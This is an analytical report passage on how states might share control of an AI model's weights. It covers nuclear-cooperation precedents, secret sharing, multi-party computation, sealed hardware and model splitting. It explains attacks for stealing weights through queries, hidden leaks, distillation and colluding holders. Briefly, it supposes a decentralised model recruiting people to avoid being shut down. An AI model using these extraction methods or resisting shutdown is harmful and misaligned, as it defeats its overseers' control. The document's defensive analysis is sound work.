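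China and India are well-known cases of nuclear help because both went on to test nuclear explosives. Many other countries accepted reactors and training and never tried to build a bomb, so these two cases cannot show how risky the help was on average. Political scientists who have tried to measure the average risk disagree about it.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) statistically analyses more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that even help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, suggests that civilian cooperation makes a government more willing to start a weapons programme by creating a body of scientific knowledge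 and a nuclear bureaucracy.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examined a much narrower kind of help, sensitive assistance, which covers help with the weapon itself, transfers of weapon-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He found that such assistance is an important determinant of who gets the bomb. Soviet help to China falls squarely within this category, but CIRUS does not. If sensitive assistance causes most of the risk, suppliers can reduce it by withholding a short list of technologies. Fuhrmann's findings, however, imply that no nuclear assistance is safe. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

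Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared states that were running or building nuclear power stations with states that were not, and found no significant difference in how often they pursued nuclear weapons. Among states that did pursue them, those with power stations were not significantly more likely to succeed. According to a news summary, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), more than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started in the 1950s, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began to do so after starting an energy programme.

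Miller accepts that nuclear power stations make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they also bring two political restraints. First, others are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort, because a state with an energy programme buys regularly from foreign firms, has reactors and scientists that intelligence agencies can watch, and usually accepts inspections. Second, the state has more to lose from sanctions.

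His critics object that the word "significant" leaves out the size of the difference. On one definition of an energy programme, a state that had one was more than twice as likely in any given year to start a weapons programme, according to CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, an openly partisan article. Both this and his claim can be true, because weapons programmes are so rare that a real doubling of the risk could fail a significance test. In an invented example, 15 weapons programmes begin over 5,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), five of them in the 1,000 country-years with energy programmes. The yearly rate is then 0.5% with an energy programme and 0.25% without. Even if energy programmes made no difference, five or more of the 15 would fall in the group with them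 by luck about one time in six.

A second difficulty for all three studies is that states that already want a bomb have reason to seek civilian help. Mao did so, and in a data set his agreements would look like a cause of the weapons programme that motivated them. Suppliers choose their partners too. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation determines who gets help. Statisticians can adjust for rivalries and wealth, but not easily for a leader's private intentions.

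The studies also conflict less than their titles suggest, because they cover different things. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, which Fuhrmann's data include but Miller does not count as a power station. China had no nuclear power stations when it tested its first bomb. Miller's finding therefore does not show that the transfers to China and India were harmless.

His account of the restraints matters more for shared AI models. Both restraints depend on a relationship that continues after the first delivery, in which the recipient makes new purchases, inspectors visit and the supplier still has something to withhold. Handing over weights does not by itself create such a relationship. A treaty could add inspections, but the recipient could do without the supplier from the first day.

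### Machines the buyer may not open

Suppliers of enrichment technology have tried to sell the use of their machines without revealing the design. Modern plants use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The difficult part is making a rotor that survives those speeds, and owners guard the technology closely.

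Under "black box" terms, the buyer runs the plant but may not look inside the centrifuges. The supplier makes them, installs them as sealed units and does any work that requires opening them. The buyer's staff control what goes in and collect what comes out. Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China on these terms from the 1990s. One was built at Lanzhou, next to the old Soviet diffusion plant, after a 1996 agreement. It started in July 2001 and makes only low-enriched uranium for reactors, according to Zhang. A French plant at Tricastin likewise runs centrifuges whose design belongs to Urenco, a company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and Germany.

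This does more to protect the supplier's design than to restrain the buyer. A buyer that shut out inspectors could try to run the gas through the machines repeatedly until it was enriched enough for a bomb. If the supplier called its technicians home, the plant would lose capacity only as its centrifuges failed, and they can run for many years.

Only the contract, the supplier's visits and the fear of losing future deliveries keep a buyer from taking a sealed unit apart in its own building. Few buyers would gain much quickly, because making thousands of rotors takes far more than knowing what one looks like. By 2010 China was running a commercial demonstration plant at Lanzhou with its own centrifuges, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its engineers had learned anything from the Russian ones.

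The worst known loss of centrifuge technology came through a subcontractor's employee rather than a customer. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. The LLaMA leak also came through somebody with legitimate access.

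Sealed processors would apply the black-box idea to AI, with the weights readable only inside a chip that the recipient may not open. But a recipient that breaks the seal on a centrifuge still has to learn how to build one, whereas a recipient that extracts the weights from a single chip has the complete model.

### Knowledge in people and knowledge in files

A buyer with a dismantled centrifuge lacks tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that experienced people have and cannot fully write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing a bomb depends heavily on such knowledge, which people pass on by working together for years. Part of their evidence was that later nuclear programmes needed years of their own work even when they had detailed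 information about earlier bombs. They also concluded that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die out with the people who had it, and the world would partly have to invent the bomb again.

The withdrawal of Soviet specialists hurt China because much of what it was buying was their knowledge. It failed to stop China because many Chinese scientists had by then worked beside them. Kroenig, quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal, counts the chance to "acquire tacit knowledge from advanced scientific communities" among the main benefits of foreign help.

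Bomb drawings can be nearly worthless without experienced engineers. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme at the end of 2003, it handed over drawings that Khan's network had sold to it, which appeared to be of a Chinese design from the 1960s. The design had passed from China to Pakistan and then to Libya, which shows how far a transfer can spread beyond its first recipient. Libya had neither the fissile material nor the experienced engineers to use the design.

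Model weights differ from this nuclear help in the respect that mattered most. An exact copy of a model performs as well for its new holder as for the old one, and running it takes ordinary software skills that many countries have. The weights already reflect whatever judgement the developers needed to train the model. They also do not lose that knowledge through disuse, so the slow uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe cannot happen as long as somebody keeps the file and hardware that can run it.

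Weights are also harder to withdraw because decryption hands over the whole model at once. Nuclear help to China arrived over several years, and Khrushchev changed his mind with 21 of the 30 projects unfinished. If a quorum changed its mind after decrypting a model, it could withhold only future versions and technical support.

In another respect, nuclear help lasts longer than shared weights. China and India learned skills from it and used them to do more than their suppliers had intended. China, for example, exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Having a model's weights helps a recipient adapt that model and build smaller copies, but the recipient does not learn from them how to train the next one. A state that receives only the weights has one model, which newer ones will overtake.

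Chips are the remaining difference, and they are like neither fuel nor know-how. They are not used up like the enriched uranium at Tarapur, so a recipient could keep using the ones it has after an embargo. But over some years chips fail and become outdated, and very few companies can make advanced ones, so the recipient could not easily make its own replacements the way India made fuel for CIRUS.

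## Using shared weights without assembling them

The buyer of a black-box centrifuge plant gets enriched uranium from machines it is not allowed to open. States that share an AI model could aim for a similar arrangement, in which members get answers from weights that none of them can read.

In use without assembly, the quorum authorises uses of the model, and the weights never appear in readable form outside the protection of encryption, secret sharing, or a processor sealed against its operators. The recipient gets only the model's answers to the prompts that the quorum's vote covers. If the quorum voted to decrypt the weights instead, the recipient could run the model on any prompt for as long as it liked.

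Shamir's shares already allow a very small version of this. The 2-of-3 example hid the number 7 behind the shares 10, 2 and 5, modulo 11. Suppose 7 is the only weight of a tiny model, which multiplies its input by 7. For the input 2, holder 1 doubles her share to get 20, which is 9 modulo 11, and holder 2 doubles his to get 4. The line through these two results has a slope of 4 − 9 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so its height at zero is 9 − 6 = 3. This matches the model's answer, 7 × 2 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and the holders found it without rebuilding the 7.

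Governments would vote on a policy covering who may use the model, for what, how much and until when, and their machines would apply it automatically. They could not vote on every token, since even the single server estimated earlier would produce 43 million a day.

### Proposals for shared control

Researchers have discussed dividing control over a model in this way since at least 2018, when *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, by Martic and colleagues, described two cryptographic methods. With homomorphic encryption, an outsider can train or run a model without decrypting it, while several parties share the key and so control how anyone uses it. With multi-party computation (MPC), each party computes on its own shares of the numbers, as the two holders did above. Martic and colleagues rejected both methods for training large neural networks because of the overhead, and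 instead studied giving each party a different part of the model.

The cryptographic schemes of the time handled very small models. In *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019), several owners add their public keys together and encrypt their models under the sum. In the scheme's basic example, a model is a one-bit threshold and two possible answers. The model returns the first answer if the user's input bit equals the threshold, and the second if it doesn't. A separate computer does the calculation on encrypted values.

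Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) make a political case for such schemes in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Threshold decryption has what they call the copy problem, meaning that whoever receives information controls it from then on. Hosted access solves this because the owner can set rules and withdraw access, but the owner then has to be trustworthy. An appointed overseer would have to be trustworthy too, since it learns more than anyone and could misuse that information. MPC lets several parties police one another, and its cryptography prevents violations that a contract could only punish. Bluemke and colleagues thought this would suit groups that had pooled data, computing power or talent to build a model and wanted to divide the profits.

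Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define the idea more strictly. Under shared model governance, nobody can train or run the model unless all parties agree. In the notation used here, that is n-of-n, which gives every member a veto over every use. A group of states would probably want a lower quorum, so that one hostile or absent member could not block the model's use. Reuel and colleagues list model splitting, MPC, homomorphic encryption and attested hardware as possible routes, and call for basic demonstrations of all of them.

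The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security had already built a prototype of the hardware route, described in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). A "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on its own Intel processors. The processors are meant to hide the weights from the borrower, report how much it uses the model, and include an off-switch that it cannot remove. The prototype ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and its developers warned that it was slow and open to some hardware attacks. They suggested that the United States could lease models to its allies this way. But one custodian controls the switch, so an ally would be as exposed to a cutoff as if it sent its requests abroad.

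OpenMined, in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, proposes replacing the custodian with a group. A company would let a representative pool of stakeholders decide whether to allow each proposed use of its model, and a sealed processor would enforce their decision. If the stakeholders were states, this would be close to having a quorum authorize use of the weights without assembling them.

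Later proposals concentrate on the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with an extra processor that checks what the chip is doing. Such a chip could encrypt weights before they leave it, possibly so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could use such chips to share a model with its rivals. The rivals could run the model privately on their own chips but could not extract the weights, and the supplier could not withdraw the model. Recipients would like that arrangement, but suppliers find use without assembly attractive because they can stop it, and here they would lose that ability. Aarne and Petrie also discuss chips that need regularly renewed licences to keep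 working. These would let the supplier stop use again, but recipients would again fear being cut off.

Shared control can also begin during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights while training the model, and only authorised chips can decrypt and run the result. Either an oversight body issues the keys or several parties must jointly authorise a release. Model locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

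*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for a US-led alliance, would let members' citizens either send requests directly to the alliance's project or use a licensed body in their own country that had received the model from the project. Local bodies would shorten delays, but they are also where such protection would matter most, because without it each of them would possess the weights.

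This year's work treats using shared weights without assembling them as promising but unbuilt. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware custody of weights could give states a basis for verifiable commitments about who deploys and uses a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related idea, requiring several signatories to approve a training run cryptographically, and reports that no prototype exists. One of its open questions is what happens when a signatory does not respond. A missing response would delay the start of a training run, but under an n-of-n rule for inference it would cut off every user at once.

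### Three questions for every design

The designs protect the weights in such different ways that it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

- What does it hide, and from whom?
- Who could still assemble the weights by colluding?
- Who can stop further use?

Most research on "private inference" protects the user's input rather than the model's weights. In the usual example, a hospital sends a patient's record in encrypted or secret-shared form, so that a company's model can analyse it without the company seeing it. The company's server holds the weights in readable form throughout. When states share a model, the weights must be hidden from the server's operator. The members will often want to hide their prompts from one another too, since a defence ministry's questions reveal a lot about its plans.

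Hiding both the weights and the input is harder than hiding only one of them. In the example above, the input, 2, was public, so each holder could double a share without talking to anyone. If the input were also secret, it would have its own line, and the holders would have to multiply the two lines. The product is a parabola, which takes three points to fix instead of two. The holders therefore need an extra participant or extra messages for each round of multiplications, and a large model has many rounds. A high reported speed for private inference may come from a system that leaves the weights readable.

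Here is how the main designs compare on the other two questions, assuming seven members and a quorum of five wherever there is a key or a set of shares to divide:

| Design | Who could assemble the weights | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold decryption | The recipient already has them | Nobody |
| Hosted access | The host already has them | The host |
| Model splitting, without duplicate parts | All seven together, or fewer if they can retrain the missing parts | Any member |
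| MPC on shared weights | Any five members | Any three members |
| Homomorphic encryption with a shared key | Any five members with the encrypted file | Any three members |
| Attested hardware with a shared key | Any five members, or whoever breaks into one chip | Whoever renews the chips' licences, if they need them |

### Collusion and refusal

When members hold shares of the weights or of the key that decrypts them, using the model without assembling its weights removes the need to reconstruct them, but the members still can. In a 5-of-7 scheme, any of the 21 possible groups of five could secretly pool their shares and reconstruct the weights. The other two members would notice nothing, because the shared system would keep answering questions as before.

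An intelligence service that broke into five members' systems would have the same five shares as five governments acting together. If each member has a 10% chance of being breached before the shares are refreshed, and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least five are breached is about 0.02%. But the breaches would not be independent if members ran the same software on the same processors, and a single flaw could expose all seven. Refreshing the shares would hinder a thief but not five members who decided to cheat together.

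If any three of the seven members refuse to take part, the remaining four have too few shares to run the model or assemble it. The same is true if three members' machines fail. If each member's machines were down 10% of the time, independently, at least three members would be down together about 2.6% of the time, or roughly nine days a year. A higher quorum makes collusion harder, but it also means that fewer refusals or breakdowns are enough to block use of the model.

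Some protocols need more participants to run the model than to steal it. The simplest way to multiply two secrets shared under a quorum of t needs 2t − 1 participants, for the same reason that a parabola takes more points to determine than a line. Weights shared 3-of-7 would take five machines to run. If three members refused, the model would stop running, but the other four would still have enough shares to assemble the weights and run it without them. A 5-of-7 scheme would need nine machines, two more than there are members, so it has to use a more elaborate method in which the holders prepare shared random numbers beforehand. The number of machines a protocol needs may therefore mislead a supplier who wants to know how many members could take its model.

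A refusal can be undone if a new government rejoins or somebody steals the shares of a member that has withdrawn. Three members can make the stop permanent by destroying their shares, because the four remaining shares reveal nothing about the secret, however powerful future computers become. If the members had shared only the file key, the encrypted weights would still exist, protected only by the cipher.

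After a decryption, no recipient can prove that it has deleted every copy. The clearest advantage of using the weights without assembling them is that three members can end the group's use of the model by each erasing a few bytes (or their share of the weights, under MPC), without having to trust anyone else to delete anything. This also means that any three can destroy a model on which the other four depend.

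Destroying shares permanently stops the recipients from using the model only if no backups of those shares survive and any shares from before a refresh were also erased. Even then, the supplier that trained the model had the weights before they were divided and will probably have kept a copy. Destroying the shares doesn't end the supplier's access unless something like model locking kept the weights encrypted from the start.

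Attested hardware changes how many compromises an attacker needs, because a single chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker must compromise many chips to train a forbidden model but may need only one to extract a model. Among other safeguards, they suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one in every thousand finished chips. That would catch a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips 63% of the time, but a single sabotaged chip only 0.1% of the time.

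### What the answers give away

All these designs return answers, which carry information about the weights. In the one-weight example, a user who sent 2 and received 3 can divide 3 by 2 modulo 11 to get 7, which is the entire model. If a model had a thousand weights and only multiplied and added, a user could recover them all with a thousand well-chosen questions. Language models are much harder to solve because they have non-linear steps between their layers, but their last step is usually a plain multiplication.

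Carlini and colleagues exploited that step in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). To choose a token, a model multiplies an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only as many independent ways as the internal list has numbers. From enough sets of scores, the researchers could work out the length of the list and then the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They recovered the matrix from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

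With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal list of 4,096 numbers, the layer has about 410 million weights, or 0.04% of a model with 1.05 trillion weights. A quorum could also block this attack by releasing only the chosen tokens, not the scores. Reuel and colleagues still list defence against extraction through queries, scores and physical side effects such as timing as an open problem.

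A corrupted program could instead leak the weights by hiding them in its answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, requires them to keep weights in isolated networks and limit how much data may flow out of each. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media. Such a limit works well for a small deployment. A token carries about two bytes, so a server producing 500 tokens per second releases about a kilobyte per second and would take more than 30 years to leak a terabyte of weights. Together, the 11,600 servers of the national service estimated earlier could leak them in about a day.

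Distillation needs only saved answers to train on, not a corrupted program. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Google reported the same month that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose its reasoning. Both reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, but distillation is a well-established method.

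A quorum member would not need fraudulent accounts to distil the model. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens. An agency of 1,000 people each using 40,000 tokens a day would receive that many in 400 days of ordinary work, and a civil service of 100,000 people would do so in four days. Companies look for distillers by monitoring customers' prompts. A design that hides each member's prompts from the others removes that defence, so the group has to choose between keeping prompts private and allowing some monitoring. The group could still limit each member's total use, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation might also prevent useful work.

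The quality of the copy depends on the skill being copied and on who is copying it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human raters, but barely closed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Narrower skills transfer better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model and reported strong results in mathematics and programming. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 20 times as many. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, and the result is usually weaker than the original outside the areas the distiller sampled. A state that already has a strong AI industry can therefore gain far more from the answers than one without.

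*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) concerns a model that many participants train and run without any of them holding all of it. According to the paper, the design works only if no participant can cheaply build an equivalent model from what it learns by taking part. Otherwise, keeping the original weights apart achieves little. A group that shares weights can limit the damage by stopping a member's access before it has collected enough answers, but the member keeps the answers it has saved and can train on them later.

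## Splitting a model's layers among several holders

Giving each party some of a model's layers is the least computationally demanding way to keep any one party from holding the whole model. A language model runs its layers in order, each turning one list of numbers into another of the same length. If seven states each held a seventh of the layers, the first would turn the user's words into such a list, run its layers and send the result to the second. The last state would choose the next token. Each state could run its layers at normal speed because its weights would be unencrypted.

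The holders exchange little data. A list of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each is about 8 kilobytes per token, so a service producing 500 tokens per second needs 33 megabits per second between neighbours, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can carry. The delay is more noticeable. If each handover took 50 milliseconds, a token would take a third of a second to pass through seven countries, and a 500-token answer would take about three minutes. The holders can process many requests at once, so the delay slows each answer but need not reduce the total output. Petals, a volunteer system that splits models this way, has reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

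Splitting the layers keeps little secret, because each holder can read its own layers and keep them permanently. The first holder sees every prompt and the last sees every answer, and the holders in between may be able to work out much of the text from the numbers they process. The model as a whole is safe only if no holder can easily rebuild the layers it lacks.

### Rebuilding the missing layers

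Martic and colleagues tested this approach in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. In their example, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. To train the model, Alice sends her layer's output to Bob, who finishes the calculation and sends back the corrections she needs to adjust her weights. Neither can train or run the model without the other.

To measure how easily one party could do without the other, the researchers assumed an attacker who has all the training data and every weight except the other party's. They trained a network, replaced one part of it with random numbers, and counted the training steps needed to restore its performance. They divided this count by the number of steps in the original training to get a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the attacker's part of the model saves no training steps.

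For two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery usually took 35% to 45% of the original training. ResNet50 regained 90% of the improvement from training in 2% to 15% of the steps that the original network had needed to get that far. The size of the missing part hardly mattered. Full recovery of ResNet50 took 35% of the original training when its first layer, with 9,536 weights, was missing, and 36% when a block of six million weights was missing. A state with a small piece may therefore be about as hard to replace as one with a large piece.

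Game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from the results of their own actions, were harder to repair. After losing its first layer, A3C needed about 66% of its original training even with the fastest method tested, perhaps because the damaged program played too badly to produce useful experience. Rainbow needed about 70%, or 39% to 52% if the attacker had records of the trained program's play. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which might make them harder to rebuild, but members of a shared scheme would have plenty of records in the model's saved answers.

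These figures are weak protection against a state. Replacing part of GPT-4 at 40% of its training cost would take about $31 million, based on RAND's figure for that cost. Martic and colleagues also call their results upper bounds, because they tried only a few retraining methods and faster ones probably exist. ResNet50, the easier network to repair partially, has skip connections, which add each block's output to its input, and language models have them too. But each experiment removed only one layer or block, while a state with a seventh of a model would have to rebuild the other six sevenths.

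Several states working together would have a better method of replacing a missing piece of the model than the researchers tested. If the holders on either side of the piece cooperate, they see all its inputs and outputs. At 500 tokens per second, they would collect 43 million examples a day and could train a replacement on them. Martic and colleagues mention access to this traffic as a threat that still needs study. Reuel and colleagues found relatively little work on splitting as a way to share control of a model.

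### Pieces that stop fitting together

Splitting has another weakness when many people take part and can come and go. Someone could keep rejoining under new names, copying a different piece each time, until they had them all. Alexander Long and others at the start-up Pluralis Research designed *Unextractable Protocol Models* to prevent this. Their method periodically changes the pieces so that those copied at different times do not fit together.

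It relies on the fact that only two neighbouring holders need to understand the list of numbers that passes between them. They can change its form as often as they like:

1. The holder of the earlier piece draws a random invertible matrix T, a square table of numbers that mixes the entries of a list in a way that a second matrix, T⁻¹, exactly undoes.
2. It sends both matrices to the holder of the later piece.
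3. The earlier holder multiplies the last matrix in its piece by T, and the later holder multiplies the first matrix in its piece by T⁻¹.
4. Both delete T and T⁻¹, and repeat the procedure with a new T after a fixed interval.

Suppose each piece is a single 2-by-2 matrix, written with a slash between its rows. The earlier holder has [1 2 / 0 1], the later one has [3 1 / 1 0], and the input is (1, 2). Multiplying the input by the first matrix adds the first row to twice the second row, which gives (1, 4). Multiplying that by the second matrix gives the output (7, 1).

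Now let T be [2 1 / 1 1], so that T⁻¹ is [1 −1 / −1 2]. The table shows what happens to the same input when the pieces come from the same time and when they do not:

| Pieces | Earlier matrix | Later matrix | List passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | [1 2 / 0 1] | [3 1 / 1 0] | (1, 4) | (7, 1) |
| Both new | [4 3 / 1 1] | [2 1 / −1 −1] | (6, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Old earlier, new later | [1 2 / 0 1] | [2 1 / −1 −1] | (1, 4) | (−2, −3) |
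| New earlier, old later | [4 3 / 1 1] | [3 1 / 1 0] | (6, 5) | (23, 6) |

A real piece also contains non-linear steps, but the method changes only the matrices around them. Each skip connection needs a matrix that depends on the transforms at both ends of its layer, so a stolen piece fits only if both of its neighbours come from about the same time. Holders know the newest transform at their own boundaries, so they could align pieces that are one step apart. The design therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before taking part. An attacker has to hold every piece within three consecutive steps to assemble the model.

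### What the tests showed

The researchers applied 10,000 transforms to two small language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. With numbers stored in 32 bits, the models predicted text as well as before. With 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. The researchers fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk, applying each transform to that copy, and making the working copy from it. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days. A year would take about a million, but with the kind of transform they recommend, the estimated error grows only in proportion to the number of transforms and would still be small.

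For Llama-3.2-1B, applying a transform every 30 seconds increased running time by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and memory use by 10%. Most of the extra time went into generating the random matrices. For a model whose lists are four times as long, generating each matrix would take roughly 64 times as much arithmetic, or about three seconds instead of 0.05. But a separate processor could prepare matrices in advance.

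To test an attack, the researchers gave every layer of the Llama model a mismatched transform and joined the layers together. The result predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same quality, or at least 80% with a stricter quality target. An attacker who copied every piece, but at different times, would therefore save at most 40% of the training.

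The evidence is for small models only. The largest model the researchers trained with the method, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a seven-hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4. They also simulated all the participants on one machine and did not study leaks through side channels such as timing. However, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Unextractable Protocol Models* for its main track in 2025.

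Pluralis also has a commercial interest in the result. Its business is decentralised training, in which many participants pool their computers over the internet, and in its *A Third Path* the contributors share in the money a model earns. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, explains that this requires weights nobody can extract, because otherwise somebody could take the finished model, run it more cheaply in one data centre, and leave the contributors with nothing to sell.

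Pluralis has trained larger models over the internet, with up to 13 billion parameters in September 2026, according to its *What is Agora?*. The company describes those runs as tests of coordination, efficiency and stability, not of secrecy. The largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than centralised training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

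### A few states instead of many strangers

The design assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of a large number of machines. Suppose a network cuts a model into 20 pieces and runs five copies of each, using 100 of its 1,000 machines at a time. The formula in *Unextractable Protocol Models* gives an attacker with 10 of the 1,000 machines about one chance in 100 billion of holding all 20 pieces within any three consecutive steps during a year. An attacker with 300 machines has a 91% chance of doing so in any given three steps, which take about a minute and a half. The formula assumes that the network reassigns the pieces at every step, so a network that moved them rarely would give the larger attacker fewer chances.

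Seven states that each held a seventh of the model could copy their pieces at the same moment and combine them, without relying on chance. The transforms do not protect against holders who cooperate. In the small example, the two new matrices together give the right answer, and nobody needs to know T.

These transforms do help against theft. A spy who copied one member's piece in January and another's in March would have two pieces that did not fit together, much as share refreshing defeats a thief who steals key shares slowly. The group could also use the transforms to expel a member, if another member had a copy of that member's piece. The expelled member's own copy would no longer fit after the next two transforms.

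A spy might still get around the transforms by sending the same text through the model twice. In the example, the input (1, 2) produces the list (1, 4) before the transform and (6, 5) after it. A second input, (1, 0), produces (1, 2) and then (4, 3). T is the only matrix that turns both old lists into the new ones. For lists of 2,048 numbers, the spy needs at least 2,048 suitable pairs of old and new lists. Each token supplies one pair, so a few pages of text might be enough. Long and his co-authors consider identical inputs unlikely because their network sends each request to machines chosen at random. But a state that used the model daily and had broken into other members' machines could send identical inputs on purpose.

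Splitting also makes it hard to set a quorum below all seven members. Without duplicate pieces, the model stops whenever any member is absent. If each member's machines worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the model would be available only 48% of the time. To let any five members run it, the group could use the scheme from Shamir's padlocks, cutting the model into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of four, and giving each piece to the three members outside that group. Any five members would then have every piece between them.

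Any four members, however, would lack only one of the 35 pieces. They would hold about 97% of the model, including the layers on both sides of the gap, and could use the normal service to collect examples of what the missing piece does. The 60% repair cost would not protect the group, because their pieces would all come from the same moment and would fit together. With secret sharing, four shares reveal nothing when five are needed.

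### The No-Off Problem

Spreading a model over a very large number of machines would make pooling harder, but would also make the model harder to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his approach. A few people can stop a model in a data centre by cutting the power. A model spread over many machines keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold one copy of every piece, so stopping it would require nearly all the participants to leave within a short time.

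The speed at which machines leave matters because the network can repair itself. In the network of 1,000 machines, 20 are enough to hold the model. If participants left one by one, the others could copy each piece to a spare machine before its last copy disappeared, and the model would survive until fewer than 20 machines remained. If half of the machines failed at once, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one piece lost all five copies. If 90% failed at once, the model would almost certainly be lost.

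The participants also have a reason to stay, since they earn money while the model runs. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit new participants, either because its training went wrong or because somebody designed it to. Opponents could try to ruin a training run by joining it and submitting bad updates, but this would not work if the network could check every contribution almost perfectly and with little computation. They might then have to disrupt the communication lines instead. Nobody can inspect the weights of such a model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges that this rules out some safety evaluations and could help people who want to host harmful services without fear of a takedown. It suggests that a varied group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour.

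Long nevertheless argues that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk. Participants would know the training data and methods, no single company or government would control the model, and nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards. A developer can provide the first benefit by publishing the data and methods, without splitting up the weights. The other two also matter to a group of states, but it needs to be able to stop the model as well.

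If a handful of states hold a model's layers with no duplicates, any one of them could stop the model by withdrawing. But the stop might not last. If a member destroys its layers rather than a key share, the others can rebuild them for perhaps 40% of the original training cost or less.

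## Computing on secret shares and its cost per token

Under multi-party computation (MPC), each state holds only shares of every weight, so no state has a readable piece of the model to keep. This works in principle for a model of any size, but it is extremely slow, and a leading model might take minutes or hours to produce each token.

### Multiplying numbers that nobody sees

The MPC systems described here mostly use additive shares, which are random numbers that add up to the secret. As with Shamir's shares, the arithmetic keeps only remainders. This example uses remainders after division by 100, while real systems often divide by 2⁶⁴.

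Suppose a model has a weight x of 6 and a user sends an input y of 7. All sums keep only their last two digits. Machine A holds 81 as its share of the weight and machine B holds 25, which add up to 106, or 6. Their shares of the input are 40 and 67. To add x and y, each machine adds its own two shares. A gets 21 and B gets 92, which add up to 113, or 13. The machines exchange no messages, so addition takes almost no time.

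Multiplication is harder because the full product includes terms such as 81 × 67, which combine a number from each machine. The usual solution is a triple prepared in advance. Somebody picks two random numbers, a = 2 and b = 5, multiplies them to get c = 10, and gives each machine a share of all three. The machines then publish two differences, x − a and y − b:

| | Machine A | Machine B | Sum modulo 100 |
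|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| Input y | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| Prepared a | 60 | 42 | 2 |
| Prepared b | 13 | 92 | 5 |
| Prepared c | 77 | 33 | 10 |
| x − a, published | 21 | 83 | 4 |
| y − b, published | 27 | 75 | 2 |
| Product | 57 | 85 | 42 |

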